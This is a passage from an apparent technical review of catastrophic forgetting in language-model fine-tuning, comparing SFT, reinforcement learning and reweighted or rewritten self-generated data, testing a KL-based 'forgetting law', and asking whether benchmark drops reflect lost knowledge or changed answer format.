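The benefit was clearer when the model learned tasks in sequence. After training on iGSM, MedCalc and IFEval in turn, the Qwen model scored 70.0% on iGSM with Anchored Learning and 33.0% with low-rate SFT. The two methods were nearly equal on the general benchmarks, at 51.8% and 52.3%. Anchored Learning takes 1.5 to 2 times the resources of SFT.

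### The regularised objective without fresh samples

PG-SFT and Anchored Learning imitate demonstrations. A developer who has a reward instead can optimise the KL-regularised objective itself on a fixed dataset, as Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. Their method, BOLT, samples several answers per prompt from the starting model, scores them once, and runs SFT with each answer's loss multiplied by

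w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Weighted SFT fits the model to a distribution proportional to each answer's sampling probability times its weight. If the answers are sampled from the starting model π0 and each is weighted by exp(r(y)/β)/Z, this distribution is π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the optimal policy of the penalised reward objective. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, each correct answer gets a weight of 2.08 and each wrong one 0.28, and the fitted model is right 83% of the time, the same as π*. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to π* and BOLT minimises the forward KL, but both have the same optimum if the model can represent π*.

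The method only reweights sampled answers, so it cannot learn from an answer that never appeared. Shu and colleagues prove that the best policy restricted to the stored answers falls short of the optimum by β·log(1/P), where P is the probability that π* gives to those answers. If the sample contains every answer except B, and β is 0.05, then P is 0.75 and the shortfall is equivalent to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Training for more epochs cannot reduce it. If the starting model solves a prompt with probability p, it needs on the order of 1/p samples to produce a correct answer. BOLT can refresh its data by sampling from the updated model, but each refresh also moves the anchor, so K exact rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/K.

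On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BOLT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 87.7% to 90.7%, while GRPO reached 90.0% and SFT on reference solutions 88.4%. BOLT's training took 6.8 hours and GRPO's 45. Shu and colleagues also ran four tests of abilities the model already had. Scores on RACE-high, a reading test, rose with every method. On the other three, which test common sense, scores fell by an average of 0.4 points with BOLT, 0.7 with GRPO and 1.4 with SFT.

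This check provides little evidence about forgetting. SFT itself lost at most two points on any benchmark, so BOLT had hardly any forgetting to prevent. Shu and colleagues describe the check as incomplete, note that the values come from single runs without confidence intervals, and advise measuring retention directly instead of inferring it from the theory. The experiment does show that a developer can match GRPO's gain on an easy task with answers sampled before training starts.

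### Rewriting an expert's answers

Filtering the starting model's answers works only on prompts that the model can already solve. To get the same kind of data for harder prompts, *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) starts with an expert's answer and rewords it. The paper's stated target is the starting model's distribution restricted to answers equivalent to the expert's. This is the KL-minimal solution of Lemma 5.1, with "equivalent to the expert's answer" in place of "correct".

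The procedure, called projection sampling, builds each answer in blocks. The starting model is given the question, the expert's answer and a partial response, and continues the response in its own words. The procedure then repeatedly cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and compares how probable the old and new versions are under the starting model when it is not given the expert's answer. With ten such attempts per block, the text keeps the right answer 94% to 96% of the time but reads much more like the model's own.

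To save computation, Karan and colleagues accept a new version only if it is more likely than the old one. In theory, the procedure should sometimes accept a less likely version so that the results follow the starting model's distribution. In the four-answer example, their rule would always end at A, with a KL divergence of 1.20 instead of the minimum of 0.92. The data are therefore close to the starting model but narrower than the KL-minimal solution.

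The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on chemistry or medical questions. The number after the slash is its average on five older benchmarks. "Single rewrite" means the model rewrote each expert answer only once.

| Method | Chemistry / older | Medicine / older |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 / 60.3 | 35.3 / 60.3 |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 / 52.0 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
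| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| SFT on projection samples | 66.0 / 58.6 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

On chemistry, models trained with SFT on a fixed dataset learned more and forgot less than those trained with on-policy self-distillation, a method of the same kind as SDFT. On mathematics with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SFT also beat GRPO on the new task (49.5% to 45.7%), and its average on older tests stayed within a point of both GRPO's and the starting model's. These results contradict a strict version of the on-policy position, since the answers never changed during training.

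Medicine was a harder case, with every method losing at least 8 points. Ten rounds of resampling preserved hardly more than a single rewrite. Most of the advantage over SFT came from one mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, where the SFT model fell from 91.8% to 36.4%. On MMLU, projection sampling scored 52.3%, below SFT's 61.4%. Rewriting may have protected the habit of working through a problem better than it protected knowledge.

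The plain SFT baseline may also be weaker than necessary. Karan and colleagues searched learning rates from 5e-6 to 5e-5, but when Joshi and colleagues retuned SFT for the same Qwen model on chemistry, the model lost much less of its earlier ability, though they measured this on different tests.

A further experiment shows that the rewriting has to suit the particular model. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on chemistry answers they had rewritten for Olmo, another open model, Qwen's accuracy was 57.3%, below the 61.8% it reached when trained on the expert's original answers. If the rewritten answers were simply clearer or cleaner, they would have helped Qwen too. The experiment did not measure Qwen's older abilities.

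Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out that a model prompted to rewrite an expert's answer writes what is natural with that answer in front of it, which may differ from what it would write given the question alone. They therefore used GRPO to train a separate rewriter. A rewrite gets no reward unless its final answer is correct and another language model accepts its reasoning. If it passes, it gets more reward for being likely under the starting model given only the question, and for differing from other rewrites of the same answer. They then train the starting model on the rewrites by ordinary SFT, using the expert's original answer wherever the rewriter failed.

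The table gives the gain on mathematics and the drop on general benchmarks. The "prompted rewriting" row is for a 2024 method also called SDFT, which is unrelated to the on-policy one.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0 / 4.7 | 2.9 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 7.8 |
| Prompted rewriting | 1.4 / 3.5 | 0.9 / 4.9 | 3.2 / 5.2 |
| GRPO | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 2.0 | 2.9 / 4.3 |
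| SFT on the trained rewriter's answers | 2.7 / 1.4 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 5.9 / 3.0 |

All three models learned more from SFT on a fixed dataset of the trained rewriter's answers than from GRPO, and forgot about as little or less. GRPO's gains may have been small because it did not use the expert solutions, but the relevant comparison is retention. The method still requires reinforcement learning, because the rewriter is itself trained with GRPO on 50,000 problems. A developer could perhaps reuse one rewriter for several datasets, since Wang, Liu and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a rewriter trained on mathematics also works for logic and medical questions.

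Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (*TMS*; Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first runs ordinary SFT and saves ten checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint answers every training prompt, and a fresh copy of the starting model then trains on a mixture of 75% checkpoint answers and 25% original ones. Because the checkpoints come from different stages of fine-tuning, many of their answers fall between those of the starting model and the fine-tuned one in style and skill. The method needs no reward or rewriter, and it does not check whether the checkpoints' answers are correct.

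Khan and colleagues report that this mixture retains more than both standard and iterative SFT, though they still call reinforcement learning the gold standard for retention. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned about as much from the mixture as from the alternatives, scoring 62.8% against 62.4% with SFT and 63.5% with GRPO. It also kept more variety in its answers than with SFT, solving 74.0% of problems when given 100 attempts at each, compared with 74.0% for GRPO and 66.0% for SFT.

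Their explanation fits their own data less well. They attribute forgetting to a growing mismatch between a changing model and fixed answers, which they detect by a rise in the loss on held-out examples. During SFT on MATH, that loss fell until step 1,000 and rose afterwards. But most of the forgetting came before the rise. The model's score on ARC-C, a science test, dropped from 66.9% to 52.3% by step 1,000 and lost only another 7 points over the next 4,000 steps. The initial distance between the answers and the model, or the size of the early updates, would explain that timing better.

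### The conflict over Self-SFT

Chen and colleagues found heavy forgetting with Self-SFT, which seems odd given the rewriting results. Self-SFT trains on samples from the KL-minimal solution that rewriting tries to approximate, so by the reasoning in *RL's Razor* it should forget little.

Later experiments fit *RL's Razor* better. In the table from Wang, Sun and colleagues, Self-SFT lost between 0 and 4.4 points on tasks where SFT at 1e-5 lost up to 55. Iterative-SFT, which uses newer answers, forgot slightly more on all three tasks, though it also learned more on two of them. Shu and colleagues include a baseline called Refit, which weights each stored answer by its reward. When rewards are 1 or 0, this is Self-SFT, and it lost at most 1.2 points on any of the four benchmarks. These results are not conclusive, because Self-SFT gained at most 13 points in the first study and 1.5 on GSM8K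 in the second, and a model that learns little would be expected to forget little. They do show that training on old answers does not always cause heavy forgetting.

Something in Chen and colleagues' set-up must therefore have made Self-SFT worse, and there are four plausible candidates.

One possible cause is the small sample of five answers per prompt, which would miss B 59% of the time in the four-answer example. But this bias should largely cancel over more than 10,000 prompts if the model learns general habits instead of individual answers. Shu and colleagues saw almost no forgetting with eight answers per prompt, only slightly more than five. A small sample probably does serious harm only when something else makes the model memorise it.

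Filtering also removes every prompt for which all five answers were wrong, so the remaining data lean towards easy questions. This cannot explain much on MMLU, where each question has four options and random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in five attempts for 76% of the questions. It is also unclear why leaving out a prompt should damage unrelated abilities. BOLT still trains on these prompts. Equal rewards give every stored answer a weight of 1, so the model learns to reproduce its own output. That could act as a mild anchor, but Refit, which ignores such prompts, also forgot little.

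Repetition is a more likely explanation. On the first pass, each answer is a new sample from a model close to the one being trained. By the second pass, the model has already trained on that exact text, and raising its probability again favours it over equally good answers that weren't sampled. Iterative-SFT replaces the second pass with new answers, and Chen and colleagues found that it caused much less forgetting. BOLT's results on the trained task show a similar pattern. Qwen3.5-9B reached 95.1% on GSM8K after 16,000 steps on a fixed set of its own answers, then fell back to its starting score of 92.0% by step 24,000. With refreshed answers, its score also declined, but only from 96.4% to 94.4%.

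Even good data could damage a model if the learning rate is too high. A model's own unfiltered answers have an average gradient of zero, but the gradient of a single batch is not exactly zero. Each step therefore adds random movement to the weights in proportion to the learning rate η, and over n independent steps the squared distance of this movement grows as n·η². Training at a tenth of the rate for ten times as many steps covers the same distance in the intended direction with a tenth of the squared random movement. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Self-SFT forgot less at the lower of two learning rates.

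A high learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation because, unless Chen and colleagues lowered it for Iterative-SFT, the same rate did little harm when the answers were new. Most likely, large steps made the models memorise a handful of answers, and the second pass made the memorisation worse. If so, *RL's Razor* is right about which fixed data work best, and Chen and colleagues are right that sampling new answers protects a model trained at harsh settings.

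### A run that would decide between them

Llama 1B on MMLU is the natural place to test this, since Self-SFT did the most damage there. The researcher would sample the starting model until it had ten correct answers for each of several thousand prompts, and train every run on the same prompts for two epochs. All runs would use the same five answers per prompt in the first epoch and differ only in the second:

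- the same five answers again;
- the other five answers from the starting model, which are equally old but new to the model in training;
- five correct answers from the model as it stands after the first epoch.

Each version needs several learning rates, say 1e-4, 2e-5 and 5e-6, with smaller batches at the lower rates so that those runs take enough steps to learn the new task. The versions can then be compared by how much prior knowledge they lose for the same gain on that task. This comparison can't be made from existing studies, because Iterative-SFT changes the age of the answers, how often they are repeated and the set of solvable prompts at the same time.

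If repetition causes the forgetting, the first version should forget heavily and the other two should not. If preventing forgetting requires answers from the current model, as the strict on-policy position holds, the second version should forget nearly as much as the first. If the learning rate is the cause, all three should forget heavily at 1e-4 and very little at 5e-6. Repeating the second version with 50 answers per prompt instead of ten, and one pass through them, would test the effect of the small sample. Adding back the unsolved prompts with the model's own wrong answers would test the effect of filtering.

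A control run on the starting model's unfiltered answers, both right and wrong, would make the results easier to interpret. The target of that run is the starting model itself, so perfect training would change nothing. Any drop must therefore come from the finite sample, the repetition or the size of the steps.

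## Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

The accounts based on data and on the objective could both be right if forgetting depends on how far a model ends up from its starting point. On-policy sampling and an anchor would then be two ways of keeping that distance small, and a low learning rate might be a third. This explanation requires distance to govern forgetting regardless of the method that produced it, as Shenfeld and colleagues claim it does. Later measurements on language models show a looser relationship, with some clear exceptions.

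### The forgetting law

Under Shenfeld and colleagues' "forgetting law", forgetting depends on KL(π0‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task. Much of the law's appeal is that a developer can measure this quantity during fine-tuning without data from old tasks. Others have begun to build on it. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume the law holds when they argue that SDPO's teacher causes extra forgetting.

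The best evidence comes from ParityMNIST, the toy task with ten possible labels. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted how much worse the network became at classifying clothing against its KL divergence from the starting network. Reinforcement learning and SFT runs fell on a single curve, and a quadratic in KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two versions of SFT with different labels traded off learning and forgetting differently, but their points also lay on this curve. That overlap is more persuasive than the high R², because KL and forgetting both grow during training and so would rise together within any one method.

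For the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors from an ordinary quadratic fit always average zero, whether they come from noise or from a factor the curve omits. Checking whether the models from one method or one task lie mostly above the curve would be more informative.

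Shenfeld and colleagues also tried other predictors on ParityMNIST:

| Predictor | R² of a quadratic fit |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-error (L2) distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
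| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

Forward KL predicts forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, so the direction of the KL matters much less here than comparing outputs instead of weights. Some networks changed their weights a lot and forgot little, while others did the opposite.

The low score of the Fisher-weighted measure is surprising. For small changes in the weights, the square of this distance approximates twice the KL divergence on the old task's inputs, which ought to predict forgetting better than anything measured on the new task. Perhaps the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold.

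Shenfeld and colleagues also examined a suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds very small updates to zero. When they trained with more precise numbers, performance was the same but the updates were no longer sparse.

All the scores in the table come from the toy task, so they don't show that KL predicts forgetting better than the alternatives in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues did compare language models' internal representations, using how each model arranged random Wikipedia paragraphs relative to one another. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at similar accuracy on the new task. Since the two methods also differ in KL, this comparison doesn't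 show whether KL or representational similarity predicts forgetting better.

### Chen and colleagues' check

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smaller models. Each cell below gives KL(π0‖π) and then the drop in percentage points.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
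| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

For both models, GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every column, as the law predicts. But across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and drop is only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation.

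Pooling the three tasks makes the relationship between distance and forgetting look weaker than it is, because the SFT distances are more than ten times as large on Countdown as on IFEval, while the drops are on the same scale. Within each task, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each is based on only six points.

Even those correlations come largely from the gap between GRPO and the other methods. Self-SFT and SFT can be compared on six combinations of model and task, and the run with the larger KL had the larger drop in only two. Qwen trained on MMLU with Self-SFT had a KL of 3.0 and dropped 14.0 points, while with SFT it had a KL of 9.2 and dropped 11.9. Llama trained on the same task with GRPO had a KL of 4.1, larger than Qwen's with Self-SFT, but lost almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship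 is "still not fully understood".

The table helps explain why Self-SFT caused so much forgetting. On the closeness account, it should have stayed near the starting model, but in most of these runs it didn't. For a prompt that a model answers correctly 99.9% of the time, the smallest possible KL(π0‖π) is at most 6.9, yet Self-SFT reached 39 with Llama on MMLU and about 800 to 900 on Countdown. The models moved much further than the task required, which fits the idea that they memorised a few answers. Only Qwen on MMLU combined a small distance with a large drop.

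### Why the estimates are noisy

Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples. The usual method is to sample an answer y from the starting model for each example, compute log[π0(y)/π(y)], and average the results. For an answer of several hundred tokens, this logarithm is a sum of several hundred terms, and a few unusual answers can dominate the average.

If one in a hundred of the starting model's answers became so unlikely after training that its log ratio was 300, or one unit per token for a 300-token answer, these answers alone would add 3 to the true KL. A sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time and include at least two of them 26% of the time, which would add 6 or more to the estimated KL. An error of this size could produce much of the difference between 3.0 and 9.2 but not the difference between 39.3 and 4.1, so the contrast between Llama's Self-SFT and GRPO on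 MMLU is much more reliable than the reversal with Qwen.

Answer length also matters because divergence can be summed over an answer or averaged over its tokens. The choice makes no difference in ParityMNIST, where an answer is a single label, but it can reverse the ranking of language model runs. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B 27 times with a frozen self-teacher, varying the dataset, the kind of extra information the teacher saw and who wrote it. Average answer length ranged from 5 to 622 tokens. One group of runs on logic problems had a KL of 4.10 per token and 20.6 per answer, while a run on mathematics had 0.09 per token and 40.4 per answer. Across all 27 runs, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.15.

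More drift tended to go with lower accuracy on old tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.48 for KL per answer and −0.19 for KL per token. Davion and Rui used reverse KL, so this is not quite a test of the law as stated. Their runs also had little forgetting, since average accuracy on old tasks never changed by more than three points. They trained each version only once, so noise could easily hide differences that small.

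*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) examines the same question in models that learn new facts from documents. KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one of two datasets and often a negative one on the other. Each correlation was calculated from only six points, so neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they do not support a single curve relating KL to forgetting across tasks.

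### When drift and retention come apart

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the exceptions in *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven ways of fine-tuning on other models' answers, including its own method. That method replaces the usual SFT target with the distribution closest to the starting model's that gives the demonstrated token at least a set probability. If that minimum is 70% and the starting model gave the token 10%, the target raises it to 70% and cuts every other token's probability to a third of what it was.

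SoFT moved the models only about a tenth as far as SFT, as measured by forward KL, and kept among the highest shares of the problems the starting model could solve. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, methods that moved the model further generally retained less. This pattern did not hold for the 7-billion-parameter model. DFT, which gives less weight to tokens the model assigns low probability, moved the model a long way, but it could still solve many of the same problems. Rho-1, which trains only on selected tokens, moved the model less but preserved fewer of its successes. On a set of short programming problems, for instance, the starting model scored 68.8%, the DFT model 71.7% and the Rho-1 model 30.2%.

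A possible reason is that KL can rise even when a model's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose the starting model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and training moves them to 99.9% and 0.1%. KL(π0‖π) is 2.09, although the same token is still the most likely. If training instead swaps the probabilities to 40% and 60%, the most likely token changes but the KL is only 0.08. DFT gives the most weight to tokens that already have a high probability under the model, so it may produce a lot of drift that raises KL without changing the most likely token. Jing and colleagues did not test this explanation.

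They also measured something slightly different from the distance in the forgetting law. Their KL compares the models' predictions on the first 128 tokens of 32 demonstrations per subject, which were written by another model rather than the starting model. Their retention score includes benchmarks close to the training tasks as well as unfamiliar ones. The results are therefore better evidence against using any convenient KL estimate as a proxy for retention than against the law itself.

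Output statistics were also an unreliable guide to forgetting. At 7 billion parameters, L2-SP, which penalises changes in the weights, produced tokens in proportions closer to the starting model's than SoFT did, but it retained fewer of the starting model's successes.

### The search for a warning sign

If distance reliably predicted forgetting, developers could skip much of the testing of old abilities. Joshi and colleagues looked for such a signal in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They tracked how far the weights had moved, in absolute and relative terms, using three norms: the total size of the changes, their Euclidean length and the largest single change. They also tracked the loss on the new task. None of these measures differed noticeably between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't.

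They did not report testing KL, so their search is not evidence against the forgetting law. Their results agree with the ParityMNIST table, in which weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. They do rule out the simplest version of the closeness account, in which a low learning rate protects old abilities because the weights move less overall.

The runs by Joshi and colleagues would make a good test of the law, because they have already measured how much each model forgot. If the law holds, the harsh SFT run on tool use should have a much larger KL than the gentle one, although the two scored almost the same on the new task. Joshi and colleagues also found that most old abilities rose and fell together across the chemistry runs, as one would expect if a single quantity drove most of the forgetting, but showing that this quantity is KL would still require measuring it.

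KL divergence from the starting model could be a useful signal early in training, because catastrophic forgetting began early in the runs studied. A developer who could compute KL only after training could just as well test the final model's old abilities.

### Prediction is not causation

KL on the new task could predict forgetting without causing it, because learning rate, the source of the answers and the length of training can each change both. For example, a high learning rate might disturb weights that the new and old tasks share, which would change the model's answers on both kinds of prompt. Reducing KL on the new task by some other means might then not reduce the forgetting.

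If a developer adds a separate set of weights that switches on only for new-task prompts, KL from the starting model on those prompts can grow without limit while every old answer stays the same. Whether the law holds therefore depends on how old and new behaviour share weights. The ParityMNIST network still forgot, even though an extra input marked each image as a digit or a piece of clothing, which was enough information to separate the tasks.

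Khan and colleagues avoid this problem with a bound that, like the one in *RL Forgets!*, depends on KL measured on the old task's own prompts. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example of why the inputs matter. In one comparison, a memory add-on changed the model's internal representations of generic text by 6.1%, while a method that merged each update into the model changed them by 30.3%. Yet the loss on previously learned tasks rose more with the memory add-on, by 0.69 against 0.46. Drift on each old task's own inputs tracked the rise in loss much better than drift on generic text did.

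One result from Shenfeld and colleagues comes closer to a mechanism. At each training step on ParityMNIST, they compared the update with the direction in weight space that would most quickly increase the loss on clothing. Steps with a larger change in KL pointed more in that direction. The measure of alignment ignores step length, so the result doesn't simply reflect bigger steps doing more damage. But they say they lack a mechanistic account of why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

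An experiment to show that KL causes forgetting would have to vary KL while holding the gain fixed. It could train on several sets of equally correct answers that lie at different distances from the starting model, with the same learning rate and number of steps. If KL is a cause, forgetting should increase with distance. The experiment should then reach the same KL in different ways, such as a high learning rate with a strong penalty and a low learning rate with none. If KL determines forgetting, models with the same gain and the same KL should forget equally. If the high-rate model still forgets more, the learning rate causes some forgetting that KL doesn't explain.

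The oracle experiment gives some evidence that distance from the starting model affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues changed the labels, and forgetting changed as predicted, but the labels also differed in randomness and in how much they resembled earlier training, which could have affected forgetting too. Results from different labels and methods fell on one curve, which suggests that distance predicts forgetting regardless of the training method, though this was shown only for a small network. There is contrary evidence from language models, where *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* found different retention after SFT and on-policy distillation even though the two had changed the model's outputs by almost the same amount.

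Varying the KL penalty in SFT is the closest thing to an intervention in language models. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A strong penalty nearly eliminated forgetting but also prevented most learning. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the models learned the new task slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot substantially less. Less learning therefore can't explain the reduced forgetting, and the result is what the closeness account predicts.

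A KL penalty does not always reduce forgetting when new-task gains are similar. In the context distillation paper, adding a penalty when training Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical documents raised the new-task score from 77.4% to 78.4% and turned an average drop of 3.7 points over seven older benchmarks into a slight gain. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same documents, a penalty of the same strength raised the new-task score from 80.8% to 81.3%, but the average drop grew from 1.5 points to 4.3. However, the coefficient only sets how strongly training penalises distance from the starting model, not how far the model moves, so a proper test of the law that this distance predicts forgetting would compare runs that reached the same KL.

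## What tests of retention measure

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from comparing benchmark scores before and after training. A score can fall because the model has lost knowledge, because it now gives answers in a format the grader rejects, or because behaviour learned from the new task masks knowledge the model still has.

Suppose a model used to name the capital of Australia correctly but now gets it wrong. If training erased the fact, the model should also fail to pick Canberra from a list of four cities, and relearning the fact should take about as long as learning a new one. If only the format changed, the model might write "Canberra" where the grader expects a letter, which anyone reading the answers would notice. If the model carried over a habit from its last training task, such as arithmetic, it might reply with an equation. That answer is wrong, but a different prompt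 or brief training on old examples should restore the correct one.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. It calls a loss of task alignment without a loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting". Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which lost abilities returned after brief retraining or with a carefully chosen prompt.

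The dispute depends on this distinction because on-policy data differ from another model's answers in style as well as source, so a model that trains on its own answers sees its usual format throughout. If SFT mainly changes the format, rewriting a fixed dataset in the model's own style should remove most of the apparent forgetting, but if SFT erases knowledge, a developer needs to train more gently or replay the old material.

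### Written answers fall further than multiple choice

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, most of the loss was on tests where the model writes a free-form answer: instruction following, code, mathematics and safety. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points across three tasks and both training methods. Scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8 points.

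The split also appeared at better settings. For each method, the table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results before and after training on bar exam questions, at the setting where gain minus drop was highest.

| Test | Answer type | Start | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Fixed options | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Fixed options | 62.0 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun reference) | Fixed options | 71.0 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
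| TruthfulQA (factuality) | Fixed options | 47.9 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | Written | 73.3 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Code | Written | 60.1 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
| MATH | Written | 72.3 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | Written | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | Written | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

After SFT, the model's scores fell by an average of 16 points on the written tests and 2.4 on the others, with nearly all of the smaller drop coming from TruthfulQA. After SDFT, they fell by 9.3 points on the written tests and 0.5 on the others. The MMLU scores suggest that the model kept its general knowledge under both methods. SDFT's advantage was largest in mathematics, but instruction following declined as much as it did under SFT.

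This comparison can't separate the effect of test format from the effect of knowledge, because the two groups of tests cover different abilities. Picking a right answer is also easier than producing one, so a model that has partly lost some knowledge might still do well on MMLU. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats, for example with multiple-choice versions of the written tests.

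Safety scores need to be read differently, because a model that complies with a harmful request is unsafe even if another prompt would make it refuse. Whether the ability to refuse is hidden or erased still matters for repairing the model, since a hidden ability should be easier to restore.

The split may also help explain why studies report different amounts of forgetting. All of Chen and colleagues' retention tests require written answers. Even on MMLU, the model is instructed to reason and then finish with a set phrase that names the option. In *RL's Razor*, four of the six language benchmarks have fixed options. The same damage to a model's writing would therefore lower Chen and colleagues' average much more than the average in *RL's Razor*.

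Multiple-choice scores can also fall sharply. When Khan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on MATH, its score on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, dropped by more than 20 points. They trained the model for long enough that it nearly memorised the training answers, which may have overwritten more knowledge than a two-epoch run would. If the model had to write out its choice, a change in its answer format could also explain part of the drop.

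### The AlpacaEval collapse

The fall in Llama 8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown may mean only that the model had learned to reply to everything with a bare equation. Reading a few dozen replies would show whether this happened. If so, the next step would be to give the model an example conversation, or the first sentence of a normal reply, and let it continue. A quick return to ordinary conversation would suggest that the model had only picked up a habit of answering with equations, while fluent but wrong replies would suggest a more serious problem.

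The smaller fall after SFT on IFEval, to 23.5%, is harder to attribute to format. The training answers came from a larger Llama chat model responding to ordinary instructions, so they should resemble replies suited to AlpacaEval. This fall is probably better evidence of real damage than the fall to zero, although the learning rate may have caused much of it.

### How a preferred style can produce wrong answers

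Learning a format can also make a model's answers wrong in meaning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model of classification. Each prompt has one correct meaning, which several tokens can express, much as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer 2 + 2. The SFT teacher always gives the correct meaning but uses some wordings more often than others. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the meaning.

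Each token's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its style, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. Suppose six tokens mean yes, six mean no, and the correct answer is yes. Meaning adds 1 point to each "yes" token. Style adds 2 points to one "no" token and subtracts 0.4 from each of the other five. It also adds 0.5 to one "yes" token and subtracts 0.1 from each of the other five. The best "no" token scores 2 and the best "yes" token scores 1.5, so the model answers no, even though the six "yes" tokens have a combined softmax probability of 61%.

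Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors on an old task the model had mastered. For this to happen, the new task's prompts must have a nonzero average, and the teacher's style preference must be stronger for one meaning than for the other. From the same starting point, with no preference among wordings, reinforcement learning with exact gradients makes no errors on either task.

A further simulation covered eight tasks in a row, with 24-dimensional prompts and six wordings per meaning. When the runs used averages over many prompts, reinforcement learning caused no forgetting at any learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.5, while SFT caused some at every rate. With only 25 prompts per task, both methods made errors, but SFT made more at each rate. The gap in the averaged runs vanished when the teacher used all wordings equally often or when the prompts had a mean of zero.

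This forgetting can be undone. The proof covers a limited period of training, and with small enough steps the errors on both tasks disappear as SFT continues. The result shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but gives little indication of how much of the forgetting in language models is due to style. The simulations contain no language model, each answer is a single token, and the starting model has no bias towards particular wordings, whereas a real chat model has many such biases.

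### Getting lost abilities back

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from on 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models specialised in mathematics, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. General scores were 33.2 points lower on average after fine-tuning.

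Several of the failures look like habits. One nutrition model, given the text "Hello, world!", replied with an amount of carbohydrate. The original models recognised non-food queries 98.8% of the time, and the nutrition models 22.6%. For meal descriptions in another language, the share of replies in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. In one mathematics example, the fine-tuned model solved the problem but used a capital R when the instructions required all lowercase.

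The mathematics models' average score on AIME also rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, while their score on MGSM, a set of school problems in several languages, fell from 90.6% to 50.2%. The models are unlikely to have forgotten school arithmetic, and trouble with other languages or with the required answer format is a more plausible explanation.

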